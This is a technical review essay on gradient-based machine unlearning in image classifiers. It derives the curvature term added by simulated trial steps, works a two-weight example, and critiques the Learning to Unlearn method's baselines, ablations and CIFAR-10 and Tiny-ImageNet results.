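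$$L_f(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_r) \approx L_f - \alpha\,\nabla L_r\cdot\nabla L_f.$$

When each objective also includes the loss used for its simulated step, both are approximately $L_f + L_r - \alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r$, so to first order in $\alpha$ it makes no difference which step the method simulates.

The optimiser moves the weights along the gradient of this expression, and the product rule gives the new part of that gradient as

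$$-\alpha\,(H_f\nabla L_r + H_r\nabla L_f),$$

where $H_f$ and $H_r$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. Patel and Qiu's Theorem 1 reaches the same result by the chain rule, which has the advantage of showing where each half comes from. With a trial forgetting step,

$$\nabla_\theta L_r(\theta') = (I-\alpha H_f)\,\nabla L_r(\theta'), \qquad \nabla L_r(\theta') \approx \nabla L_r - \alpha H_r\nabla L_f.$$

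The term $H_r\nabla L_f$ comes from evaluating the retain gradient at the displaced weights. The term $H_f\nabla L_r$ comes from the factor $I-\alpha H_f$, which accounts for how the trial step changes with $\theta$. The error is of order $\alpha^2$ if the second derivatives vary smoothly.

The expansion predates its use in unlearning. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) wanted classifiers to work on kinds of data missing from their training. They took a trial step on some of the training domains, tested it on the others, and found the same gradient product for two different losses. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) worked out which parts of the product remain in versions of MAML that need less computation. Their analysis matters a good deal for unlearning because the two halves of the gradient are so unequal there.

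### Why the curvature term matters at the first step

At the start of unlearning, $\nabla L_r$ is close to zero, so the first step of the plain sum is almost a pure forgetting step. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start their analysis from the same near-zero gradient in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*.

In the classical setting, the original model was trained on the forget set and the retain set together, so at an exact minimum of the training loss the gradients of the two sets cancel. Gradient ascent minimizes the negated forget-set loss $L_f$, so $\nabla L_r$ is a small positive multiple of $\nabla L_f$. If the forget set is a tenth of the data, the multiple is one ninth. To first order, the first ascent step therefore slightly improves performance on the retained data. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and the cancellation does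 not apply when the forget set comes from outside the training data, but it is still a good reason not to expect visible gradient conflict at the start.

The inner product $\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r$ is also close to zero at this point, which might suggest that the trial step adds nothing either. But a quantity can be zero where its slope is not. Setting $\nabla L_r = 0$ removes $H_f\nabla L_r$ and leaves $H_r\nabla L_f$ untouched, so the update follows

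$$(I - \alpha H_r)\,\nabla L_f$$

instead of $\nabla L_f$. Take a direction in weight space along which the retain loss has curvature $h$ (an eigenvector of $H_r$ with eigenvalue $h$). The trial step multiplies the forget gradient's component in that direction by $1-\alpha h$. Where the retain loss is flat, forgetting goes ahead at full strength. Where it rises steeply on either side, forgetting slows down. Huang, Cheng and colleagues derive the same factor, leaving out the step size, and identify the directions of high curvature with the weights that hold the retained knowledge.

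Curvature also determines the step that an ideal method would take. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) shows by Taylor expansion that unlearning amounts to correcting the original weights by the forget gradient, weighted by curvature. *Curvature as Decoder State* (Al Ahsan, Shihab and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives the exact version for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with a single minimum), in which the gradient is multiplied by the inverse of the curvature. For the same gradient, the weights should therefore move a quarter as far along a direction with curvature 4 as along one with curvature 1. A trial step with $\alpha = 0.1$ multiplies the gradients in these directions by 0.6 and 0.9, so the simulated update also moves the weights less along the higher-curvature direction, but still two thirds as far rather than a quarter.

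Huang, Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. They replaced the plain sum with a trial forgetting step followed by several retain steps. When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 91.96% to 94.18%, against 95.34% for the retrained model. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it rose from 77.98% to 83.45%. But accuracy on the TinyImageNet forget set also rose, from 89.90% to 93.42%, moving further from the retrained model's 85.29%. Some of the gain in test accuracy on TinyImageNet may therefore come from weaker forgetting.

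### An illustration with two weights

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A model has a shared weight $s$, which both kinds of knowledge use, and a private weight $p$, which only the unwanted knowledge uses. Both start at 0. The losses are

$$L_f = -(s+p), \qquad L_r = 2s^2,$$

so raising either weight causes forgetting, and moving $s$ away from 0 in either direction harms the retained task. The trial step $\alpha$ and the real step $\beta$ are both 0.1.

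At the start $\nabla L_f = (-1,-1)$ and $\nabla L_r = (0,0)$. The plain sum therefore moves the weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$, where the retain loss is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

The simulated update first moves a copy of the weights to the same point, $(0.1, 0.1)$. The retain gradient there is $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ in the shared direction and 0 in the private one. Adding it to the forget gradient gives $(-0.6, -1)$, and the real step moves the original weights to $(0.06, 0.1)$. The retain loss is now $0.0072$, 64% lower than with the plain sum. Forgetting, measured by $s+p$, is also 20% lower, at 0.16 instead of 0.2.

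A smaller plain step would also have done less damage, but a plain step of 0.08, which matches the simulated update's forgetting of 0.16, still gives a higher retain loss, 0.0128. The trial step does better because it changes the direction of the update, shifting more of the forgetting onto the private weight. Without the private weight, the simulated update would move $s$ to 0.06 and the plain one would move it to 0.1, so the only benefit would be that of a lower learning rate. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a more general result: along a single direction in which the two gradients strongly conflict, an update that improves one loss must worsen the other. A trial step can only help if the network has other directions in which it can forget.

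If the updates continue, the plain sum stops moving $s$ at $0.25$, where $-1 + 4s = 0$. The simulated update stops moving it at $0.15$, where $-1 + 4(s+0.1) = 0$. In both cases $p$ grows without limit because this forget loss has no lower bound. But the plain sum can also bring $s$ to exactly $0.15$ if the retain loss has a weight of $w = 5/3$, since $s$ then settles where $-1 + 4ws = 0$. The table shows the shared weight $s$ over the course of the updates.

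| Value of $s$ after | Plain sum, retain weight 1 | Plain sum, retain weight 5/3 | Simulated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 2 steps | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.096 |
| 3 steps | 0.196 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| Many steps | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Raising the retain weight to 5/3 has no effect at the first step, where the retain gradient is zero, but it makes up the difference in later steps. Someone who ran this example for a long time and compared the simulated update with a plain sum at weight 1 would find a retain loss of 0.045 against 0.125. They might well credit the trial step with an improvement that tuning the retain weight alone could have produced. A fair baseline therefore needs a search over the retain weight. Patel and Qiu include a useful control that adds the two losses, but they report no such search for it.

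In a real network, a single retain weight would probably not match the simulated update in every direction. Along a shared direction with curvature $h$ and a forget gradient of $-1$, the simulated update settles at $1/h - \alpha$ and the plain sum at $1/(wh)$, so the two match when $w = 1/(1-\alpha h)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that weight is 5/3 for a curvature of 4 but only 1.11 for a curvature of 1. At a weight of 5/3, the direction with curvature 1 would settle at 0.6, whereas the simulated update lets it reach 0.9. The simulated update therefore adds extra protection where the retain loss curves most sharply. Only a comparison with a tuned baseline can show how much this helps in a network with millions of directions.

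### The order of the losses decides what the cheap version keeps

The first-order approximation takes an ordinary gradient of the outer loss at $\theta'$ and applies it to $\theta$. This omits the factor $I - \alpha H_f$, or $I - \alpha H_r$ when the trial step is on the retain loss. The second-order term that remains contains the second derivatives of the *outer* loss. *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a pair of different losses. In unlearning, the approximation therefore has quite different effects depending on which loss is used for the trial step.

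| Update | Terms added to $\nabla L_f + \nabla L_r$ | First step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | None | $(0.1, 0.1)$ |
| Trial forgetting step, full meta-gradient | $-\alpha H_r\nabla L_f - \alpha H_f\nabla L_r$ | $(0.06, 0.1)$ |
| Trial forgetting step, first-order | $-\alpha H_r\nabla L_f$ | $(0.06, 0.1)$ |
| Trial retain step, full meta-gradient | $-\alpha H_r\nabla L_f - \alpha H_f\nabla L_r$ | $(0.06, 0.1)$ |
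| Trial retain step, first-order | $-\alpha H_f\nabla L_r$ | $(0.1, 0.1)$ |

In the example, the approximation keeps the whole effect of a trial forgetting step. The term it drops, $H_f\nabla L_r$, is zero because the forget loss is linear.

When the trial step is a retain step, the first-order version loses everything the simulated update adds to the gradient. The trial step moves the copy to $s' = s - 0.1 \times 4s = 0.6s$, so the forget loss there is $-(0.6s + p)$. The full meta-gradient is $(-0.6, -1)$, because it includes the factor 0.6 by which the trial step shrinks any change in $s$. The first-order version omits that factor and uses the forget loss's gradient at the new point, which is still $(-1,-1)$. It therefore matches the plain sum at every step, and $s$ drifts to 0.25.

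The linear forget loss makes the contrast cleaner than it would be in practice, but the result at the first step does not depend on the loss being linear. If $\nabla L_r$ is zero, a trial retain step does not move the copy, so the forget loss there is the same as before. Later in the run, $\nabla L_r$ is no longer zero, and $H_f\nabla L_r$ contributes an amount that depends on the curvature of the forget loss.

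This is why the success of first-order MAML on MiniImagenet is a poor guide for unlearning. In Nichol and colleagues' analysis of few-shot learning, the inner and outer losses come from random batches of the same task. Because those batches are interchangeable, the two terms produced by differentiating the product of their gradients are equal on average, and the first-order version keeps half of the effect, in the right direction. A forget batch and a retain batch are not interchangeable, so one term can be zero while the other accounts for the whole effect.

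First-order approximations don't always match the full meta-gradient closely in ordinary meta-learning either. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, Nichol and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for first-order MAML and 95.8% for the full version, with 20 classes and one image of each. Reptile, a method from the same paper, takes several ordinary training steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the end point. According to *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021), Reptile's updates stay close to the full meta-gradient when the steps are few and small and the inner loss is well behaved. But in *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023), which uses reinforcement learning to train route-planning networks, Reptile approximated the second-derivative term poorly.

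### Alternating ordinary steps has the same effect

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the first-order update with a trial forgetting step is

$$\theta - \alpha\nabla L_f(\theta) - \alpha\nabla L_r(\theta').$$

This is exactly where a model ends up after one ordinary forgetting step followed by one ordinary retain step, without any simulated update. In the example, the forgetting step leads to $(0.1, 0.1)$, and the retain step then reduces $s$ by $0.1 \times 0.4$, giving $(0.06, 0.1)$. Nichol and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent produces this kind of second-derivative term because it takes its steps one after another. Similarly, Huang, Cheng and colleagues regard methods that first impair a model and then repair it as a single round of their own procedure.

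If the alternation in the example continues, $s$ ends up at 0.25 after each forgetting step and 0.15 after each retain step. These are the long-run values of the plain sum and of the simulated update. Alternating the two losses can therefore give either result, depending on which step comes last.

Plain alternation is thus a second baseline that any method of this kind ought to beat. Unlike alternation, a method with a simulated update can take a larger step in the trial than in the real update ($\alpha > \beta$), use the full meta-gradient, or use different forgetting batches for the two updates. An experiment that finds a benefit over alternation would have to show that it comes from one of these differences.

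### Time, memory and the size of the trial step

Computing the update doesn't require building the matrices $H_f$ and $H_r$, which would have $10^{14}$ entries each for a network of ten million weights. The first-order version gets $H_r\nabla L_f$ from an ordinary retain gradient at a displaced point. Each update needs one retain gradient and one forget gradient, which is used for both the trial and the real step, so it needs no more gradients than the plain sum. The main extra requirement is memory for a temporary copy of the weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight.

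Computing the full meta-gradient also requires differentiating back through the trial step, so the software must keep that step's intermediate results in memory and make a further pass through them. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) lists savings in time and memory as an advantage of methods that avoid this. In unlearning with a trial retain step, however, the factor $I-\alpha H_r$, which requires this extra computation, is also what protects the retained knowledge.

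Patel and Qiu measured the time and memory their complete method used on a single graphics card. Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 took 2.82 minutes and 4,502 megabytes, compared with 2.68 minutes and 3,384 megabytes for SalUn. Scissor Hands, which projects the gradients to remove conflict explicitly, took 6.33 minutes and 4,768 megabytes. On the celebrity faces, with a tenth of the identities to forget, Patel and Qiu's method took 6.74 minutes and SalUn took 3.79. These totals are for whole methods that also differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the time and memory added by the trial step. They do suggest that the step is practical for small image networks.

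The size of the trial step, $\alpha$, sets the strength of the protection. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the method reduces to the plain sum. If $\alpha$ is too large, the factor $1-\alpha h$ becomes negative in the directions where $h$ is largest, and the update reverses the forgetting there. In the example, $\alpha = 0.25$ keeps the shared weight fixed at the first step. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the retain gradient on the copy is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the real step goes to $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The retain loss is then 0.02, the same as with the plain sum, and $s+p$ is 0, so the model has forgotten nothing. These figures come from the exact losses, so the Taylor expansion does not cause the failure. In a deep network, the terms of order $\alpha^2$ that the expansion omits make a large trial step even riskier.

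Patel and Qiu's experiments follow this pattern. Their gap to the retrained model was smallest at $\alpha = 0.01$. Unlearning was unstable at large values, and at very small ones the method behaved much like the plain sum. They list the fixed $\alpha$ as a limitation, since the best value may differ between tasks. Because $\alpha$ is one more setting to tune, leaving the baseline's retain weight at its default is again unfair.

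### What one trial step can miss

The trial step examines the retain loss a short distance away, in one direction, and unlearning may carry the weights much further. Al Ahsan and colleagues make precise what is missing. In their strongly convex setting, the exact move from the original weights to the retrained ones depends on the curvature of the retain loss *averaged along the whole path* between them. Suppose the curvature is known only to lie between $m$ and $M$. Then knowing the original weights and the gradient $g$ of the deleted data narrows the retrained model down only to a ball of radius

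$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{M}\right)\lVert g\rVert,$$

and every point of the ball is the correct answer for some retained data loss that fits those facts. Deep networks are not convex, so the theorem does not carry over directly, but there is no reason to think that local information goes further in their case. Repeating the trial at every update helps, because each one measures the curvature afresh. The sequence still never looks more than one step ahead, so it can enter a region where every available step does damage.

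The test is also noisy, because the method usually computes the retain loss on a small batch. In the aquarium-fish experiment, the other kinds of fish were the classes most at risk, and they made up about 4% of the retain set. A random batch of 50 retained images contains two of them on average, but about 13% of such batches contain none, and for those updates the test doesn't measure the damage to other fish. The errors average out over a long run, but unlearning runs are often short, and damage from an early step may be hard to undo. Drawing more of the test batch from the forget set's nearest neighbours would reduce the problem, if the developer knows which data those are.

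Finally, as Li, Yang and colleagues note, the inner product equals the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them, so it can change when the angle does not. Patel and Qiu define the product as a cosine similarity in their text, but the term they derive is not normalised. In the two-weight example, the inner product is $-1.0$ where the plain sum settles and $-0.6$ where the simulated update settles, but the cosine is $-0.71$ at both points. The conflict looks smaller after the simulated update because the retain gradient is shorter, though its direction is the same.

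A positive product can even be a sign of damage to the retained task. After the oversized trial step that sent the weights to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, both gradients push the shared weight $s$ up, because the retained task is now damaged in the opposite direction and needs repair. Li, Yang and colleagues also propose a variant that divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only the angle between them counts. In this case it would still reward the damaged model, whose cosine is $+0.71$. Either version therefore needs to be checked against the retain loss.

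## Learning to Unlearn (2024): a trial forgetting step tested on retained data

Huang and colleagues built the trial forgetting step into a full algorithm called Learning to Unlearn (LTU). A trial step alone doesn't specify which retained images to test the copy on or how to tell whether the forgetting has worked, so LTU has a loop for each problem. In every round, the first loop computes a gradient from a trial step on the forget set, tested on retained images. The second computes a gradient from a trial step against one membership-inference attack, tested against a different attack. LTU then removes the conflict between the two gradients and moves the real weights along their sum.

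### Tune a copy, test it, update the original

The loop with retained images has three phases. In meta-tune, LTU takes a batch of forget images and gives each a label drawn at random from all the classes. Write $S$ for this relabelled batch and $L$ for cross-entropy. LTU takes one step on a temporary copy of the weights:

$$L_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = L(\theta; S), \qquad \theta^{\tau} = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{tune}}(\theta).$$

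In meta-test, it computes the copy's loss on several batches $Q^1, \dots, Q^N$ of correctly labelled retained images:

$$L^i_{\text{test}}(\theta^{\tau}) = L(\theta^{\tau}; Q^i).$$

In meta-update, it discards the copy and changes the original weights to reduce both kinds of loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\text{tune}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L^i_{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{tune}}(\theta)\big)\Big).$$

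Suppose the forget batch contains a photograph of a grey cat, and its random label is "truck". The trial step raises the "truck" score of that photograph and of retained photographs of similar-looking cats. This increases the copy's loss on those retained photographs, and the gradient of that loss opposes the weight changes that raised it.

Apart from the random labels and the several batches, this is the objective $L_f(\theta) + L_r(\theta')$ from the previous section, and the same expansion applies. But LTU sums the test losses instead of averaging them, so with three retained batches, the retain loss has three times the weight of the forget loss. A plain sum of the two losses would need the same weighting for a fair comparison.

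A model that minimized the random-label loss would behave very differently from the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, a random label is correct one time in ten, so a model that learned all the random labels would get about 90% of the forget images wrong, whereas the retrained model gets 5.24% wrong. LTU can therefore succeed only if it stops well before minimizing its forgetting loss, and the resulting model depends on the number of rounds, the step sizes and the retained batches.

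### Three ways to pick the retained images

LTU works with a subset of the retain set and draws its test batches from that subset in three ways:

- Nearest in features. For each forget image, it picks the retained image with the smallest Euclidean distance between feature vectors, which come from a lightweight feature extractor.
- Nearest in labels. It turns the labels into vectors and picks a retained image whose label is closest to that of the forget image.
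- At random.

Huang and colleagues argue that retained images close to the forget set share more knowledge with it and are the most likely to be forgotten with it. The last-layer calculation in the section on entanglement supports this. Suppose the network is confident that the forgotten image is a cat, and a trial step relabels it "truck". For a retained cat whose feature vector has inner product $s$ with that of the forgotten one, the "truck" score rises by about $\alpha s$ and the "cat" score falls by about $\alpha s$, so the lead of "cat" over "truck" shrinks by about $2\alpha s$. The lead shrinks five times as much for a retained cat with $s = 10$ as for one with $s = 2$. Near neighbours therefore give the clearest early warning of collateral loss, while the step hardly affects most images in a random batch. The random batch is still needed because a change in the lower layers can damage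 performance on images far from the forget set, which testing near neighbours would miss.

How well this works depends on the extractor. If the extractor is a separate network, its similarity scores may not match how the model being unlearned represents the photographs, and the damage depends on that representation. The search also covers only the available subset of the retain set. If that subset is a random 30%, a forget image's true nearest neighbour will be missing from it 70% of the time.

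In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the label sampler is nearly the same as a random sampler. However labels are turned into vectors, the distance from "cat" to "cat" is zero, so the sampler picks a cat to match a cat whenever the subset contains one. The forget set is a random sample of the training images and has roughly the same mix of classes as the retain set, so a label-matched batch has the same mix as a random batch. The sampler would matter for forgetting a whole class, where it might choose dogs to test the forgetting of cats. Learning to Unlearn argues for using near neighbours, but none of its reported ablations removes a sampler to measure whether they help.

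### A second loop, with attacks in place of images

The second loop is meant to make the forgetting more thorough. Huang and colleagues train several membership-inference models in advance, with different architectures and training procedures. Because these models are differentiable, LTU can pass a forget image through the classifier and then through a membership-inference model, and compute how to adjust the classifier's weights to change the membership prediction.

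One attack makes a poor guide, because the classifier can learn to exploit its quirks. In each round LTU therefore picks two attacks at random, $i$ and $j$. It takes a trial step on the loss $A_i$ of the first, computes the loss $A_j$ of the second on the trial copy, and obtains

$$g_f = \nabla_\theta\Big(A_i(\theta) + A_j\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla A_i(\theta)\big)\Big).$$

The same expansion as before shows that this favours weights where the gradients of the two attack losses point the same way, so a step that defeats one attack also tends to defeat the other. LTU draws both attacks from the same pool, so the two halves of the second-derivative term are equal on average, as in few-shot learning.

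*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also builds the attack into the unlearning, but it treats the problem as a contest and uses implicit differentiation to find the gradients that limit the attacker's success. LTU's attacks are fixed before unlearning begins, which takes less computation but does not show what a new attack trained after unlearning would reveal.

### Removing the conflict between the two gradients

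Write $g_r$ for the gradient from the loop with retained images. If the cosine of the angle between $g_r$ and $g_f$ is negative, LTU subtracts from $g_f$ the part that points against $g_r$:

$$g_f' = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

Otherwise it leaves $g_f$ unchanged. The real step follows $g_r + g_f'$. Huang and colleagues call this gradient harmonisation and take the idea from multi-task learning.

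An invented example shows the trade-off. Let the first objective have gradient $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the second have gradient $g_f = (-0.5, 1)$. To first order, a step along a gradient $G$ reduces each objective in proportion to the inner product of $G$ with that objective's own gradient. The plain sum is $(0.5, 1)$, which gives 0.5 for the first objective and 0.75 for the second. The projection changes $g_f$ to $(0, 1)$ and the sum to $(1, 1)$, which doubles progress on the first objective to 1 and cuts progress on the second by a third, to 0.5. The projection always preserves the full effect of $g_r$, even when this harms the second objective. With a stronger conflict, such as $g_f = (-1, 0.5)$, the projected sum is $(1, 0.5)$ and makes the second objective worse by 0.75, whereas the plain sum would have improved it by 0.25.

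Huang and colleagues call $g_r$ the gradient for remembering, but in their update formula it includes $L_{\text{tune}}$, the random-label forgetting loss. The projection therefore removes conflict between this mixture and the gradient for deceiving the attacks. It does not act on the usual conflict between the forget loss and the retain loss. That conflict arises within $g_r$, and only the trial step addresses it.

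### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 must forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. LTU had access to 30% of the retain set, while the other methods in the table had access to all of it. The figures are means over ten runs.

| Method | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.24% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 43.29 |
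| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.63% | 99.88% | 94.06% | 2.70% | 2.37 |
| Random labels | 7.61% | 99.67% | 92.83% | 37.36% | 2.64 |
| SalUn | 4.09% | 99.41% | 93.19% | 12.58% | 2.66 |
| LTU | 4.37% | 99.83% | 93.95% | 12.97% | 2.63 |

LTU is about 16 times faster than retraining, and its average gap from retraining over the four measures is 0.36 points, compared with 0.78 for SalUn and 3.78 for fine-tuning. With half the data to forget, LTU scores 99.12% on the retain set and 90.77% on the test set, compared with 100% and 91.72% for retraining. Its average gap is then 0.94 points, compared with SalUn's 1.97. LTU comes first on balance, but Huang and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art results "consistently across all metrics" is a little too strong. Fine-tuning keeps slightly more retain and test accuracy because it forgets so little.

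Its lead depends on how much retained data it has.

| Method | Retain accuracy with 10% of the retain set | Test accuracy with 10% | Retain accuracy with 30% | Test accuracy with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.01% | 85.57% | 88.97% | 87.99% |
| Random labels | 80.55% | 78.91% | 87.16% | 80.62% |
| SalUn | 90.97% | 86.81% | 92.28% | 91.11% |
| LTU | 92.33% | 89.89% | 99.83% | 93.95% |

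With 10% of the retain set, or 4,500 images, LTU's scores fall to 92.33% and 89.89%. Huang and colleagues say that LTU's improvement over the baselines is much larger when data are scarce, but their results for SalUn and fine-tuning don't show this. LTU's lead over SalUn shrinks from 7.55 points to 1.36 in retain accuracy and stays at about 3 points in test accuracy. Its lead over fine-tuning shrinks on both measures.

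The fine-tuning row is also odd, because retain accuracy falls by 11 or 12 points. The original model already classifies its training images almost perfectly, so fine-tuning it on some of those images with their correct labels should change very little. The average gap is 7.42 points with 10% of the data and 6.29 with 30%. Leaving the model unchanged would give a gap of at most about 4.6, if its test accuracy is within a few tenths of a point of the retrained model's. A baseline that does worse than no unlearning has the wrong settings, most likely a learning rate or schedule meant for the full retain set. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well fine-tuning can do with scarce data, and the same doubt applies to the random-label and SalUn rows.

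### Tiny-ImageNet, and how far to trust the baselines

Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Tiny-ImageNet with a vision transformer, and again claim state-of-the-art results for LTU. When a random 10% of the data is to be forgotten, the retrained model has 34.24% error on the forget set, 99.98% retain accuracy and 68.23% test accuracy, and takes 102.98 minutes to train. Most of the competing methods lose much of this accuracy. Random labels leave 42.73% retain accuracy and 33.64% test accuracy, and gradient ascent leaves 16.94% and 14.38%. Only fine-tuning stays close to the retrained model, with 87.97% and 63.97%. When half the data is to be forgotten, test accuracy is 55.74% for the retrained model, 48.30% for fine-tuning and 28.72% for random labels.

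Beating such baselines shows little. Gradient ascent starts from the intact original model and degrades it gradually, so a run that drove forget error to 81.50%, when the target was 34.24%, went on too long. On CIFAR-10 the same method had little effect, with a forget error of 0.69%. In Huang, Cheng and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet, gradient ascent left 83.28% accuracy on the forget set, about two points from their retrained model. That retrained model also reached 85.49% test accuracy, 17 points more than the one in the LTU experiments, so the networks or their pretraining must have differed considerably. Researchers had few shared settings to follow. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) describe the benchmark in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* as the first for unlearning in this kind of network.

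SalUn, LTU's closest competitor, varies just as much between papers. When the task is to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, its error on the forgotten images is 4.09% in the LTU comparison and 0.00% in that of Huang, Cheng and colleagues, where accuracy shows no forgetting. The ranking of simple methods is also unstable. In one table of *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, plain fine-tuning comes closer to the retrained model than SalUn does, with relative deviations in retain, forget and test accuracy that add up to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for SalUn. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that altering the training images alone improves SalUn, random labels and fine-tuning.

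There appears to be no independent replication of LTU, and *Deep Unlearn* leaves it out. The closest thing to an outside check is a comparison with simpler methods on the same task. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024), fine-tuning with a mask reaches 99.72% retain accuracy and 93.90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random forgetting, in 2.50 minutes. Its average gap of 0.88 points is worse than LTU's 0.36, but masked fine-tuning needs no trial step, attack models or projection. The difference of about half a point is also well within the range by which SalUn's results vary between papers.

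### What the ablations isolate

Huang and colleagues removed parts of LTU one at a time, again with a random 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Version | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.24% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 43.29 |
| Full LTU | 4.37% | 99.83% | 93.95% | 12.97% | 2.63 |
| No meta-optimisation | 18.09% | 91.24% | 90.22% | 16.56% | 2.41 |
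| No feedback from retained data | 23.35% | 72.30% | 70.51% | 25.16% | 0.86 |
| No feedback from the attacks | 11.97% | 98.34% | 93.21% | 28.81% | 1.53 |
| Plain addition of the two gradients | 6.26% | 97.40% | 89.54% | 15.80% | 2.61 |
| The two gradients in alternate rounds | 7.11% | 96.13% | 87.51% | 16.03% | 2.77 |

The version without meta-optimisation replaces the trial steps and tests with ordinary training losses, so its row should show how much simulated updates help. Its retain accuracy is 8.59 points lower than LTU's, and its test accuracy is 3.73 points lower. But its forget error is 18.09%, more than three times the target, and a model that forgets too much also loses retained knowledge. A larger retain weight, a smaller step or an earlier stop would have reduced both the forget error and that loss. The main text mentions no retuning of the ablated versions, so the row compares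 LTU with a plain method run at settings that suit LTU. Part of the 8.59-point gap surely comes from the trial step, but measuring how much would require a version tuned to reach about 5% forget error.

It also removes the trial step from both loops at once. A cleaner experiment would keep only the loop with retained images and run it with and without the trial step. Huang and colleagues report only the run with the trial step. That version, which has no attack feedback, keeps 98.34% retain accuracy and 93.21% test accuracy at a forget error of 11.97%.

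The version without retained-data feedback does worst, at 72.30%, but it tests something more basic than the meta-test. It takes 0.86 minutes and the version without attacks takes 1.53, for a total of 2.39, close to the full method's 2.63. This suggests that each version drops an entire loop. If so, the version without feedback uses no retained images at all, and its result shows that some retained data is much better than none. Ordinary training on the retained images might have prevented most of the damage.

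Replacing the projection with plain addition lowers test accuracy by 4.41 points, a larger drop than removing the trial steps causes. The forget error stays within about a point of the target, so excessive forgetting can't explain the drop. But much of the conflict that the projection removes comes from LTU's own attack loop. Test accuracy is 93.21% without that loop, 89.54% with the loop and plain addition, and 93.95% with the loop and the projection. A method with no attack loop would have no such conflict to remove, so these results are little evidence of whether projection would help with an ordinary forget loss and retain loss.

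The attack loop reduces forgetting on both measures, although Huang and colleagues introduced it to make forgetting more thorough. With the loop, the forget error falls from 11.97% to 4.37%, and the share of forget images that the evaluation attack classifies as unseen falls from 28.81% to 12.97%. This is an improvement here, because random labels alone had made the model forget too much. One possible reason is that random labels leave the forget images with strange, unconfident outputs, and an attack that has learned what ordinary unseen images look like pulls those outputs back towards normal, but the ablations don't test this.

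### Random forgetting has little knowledge to separate

Huang and colleagues call random-sample forgetting "the most challenging and realistic scenario". It is realistic for privacy requests, which may come from anyone. But it is a weak test of entangled knowledge, because almost no knowledge has to be removed. With the retrained model's 5.24% error as the target, unlearning should make the original model misclassify only about 260 of the 5,000 forget images. The model has to keep everything else it knows about cats and trucks, which it also needs for the other forget images. The forget and retained images overlap almost completely in features, yet an unlearning method that did nothing would already be near the target on every accuracy measure.

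The experiment does measure whether a method can apply a disruptive forgetting loss and then stop at the right place. LTU does this well, but its near-neighbour batches may help for a reason specific to random forgetting. Training on a retained cat image with its correct label also pulls a similar forgotten cat image back towards "cat". This is the right result for random forgetting, because the retrained model also learned from the retained image. The same pull would work against forgetting in Cheng and colleagues' aquarium-fish experiment, so that experiment would be a much harder test of LTU's samplers. Huang and colleagues say that LTU also applies to whole classes and subclasses, but they report results only for random samples.

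Average test accuracy would also miss the kind of damage that simulated updates are supposed to prevent. A random forget set spreads the harm over all the classes, so no group of retained images is especially exposed, and the test can't show whether a method protects exposed groups. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan et al., 2024) instead searches for worst-case forget sets and uses them to expose weaknesses in existing methods on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and other data. Comparing LTU's three samplers on such sets would be far more informative than comparing them on another random tenth of the data.

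### Membership inference as evidence of forgetting

LTU's membership inference score of 12.97%, against 12.88% for the retrained model, looks like its most precise success. The attack comes from *SalUn* (2023), and Huang and colleagues sensibly kept it out of the second loop. Most papers in this line compute the score with a simple classifier trained to tell retained images from test images, as *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same kind of attack but reports the share of forget images still classified as members, so a lower figure there means more forgetting. Huang and colleagues describe their score only as the attack's accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuning, which forgets almost nothing, scores 2.70%, so their score must be the share of forget images classified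 as non-members.

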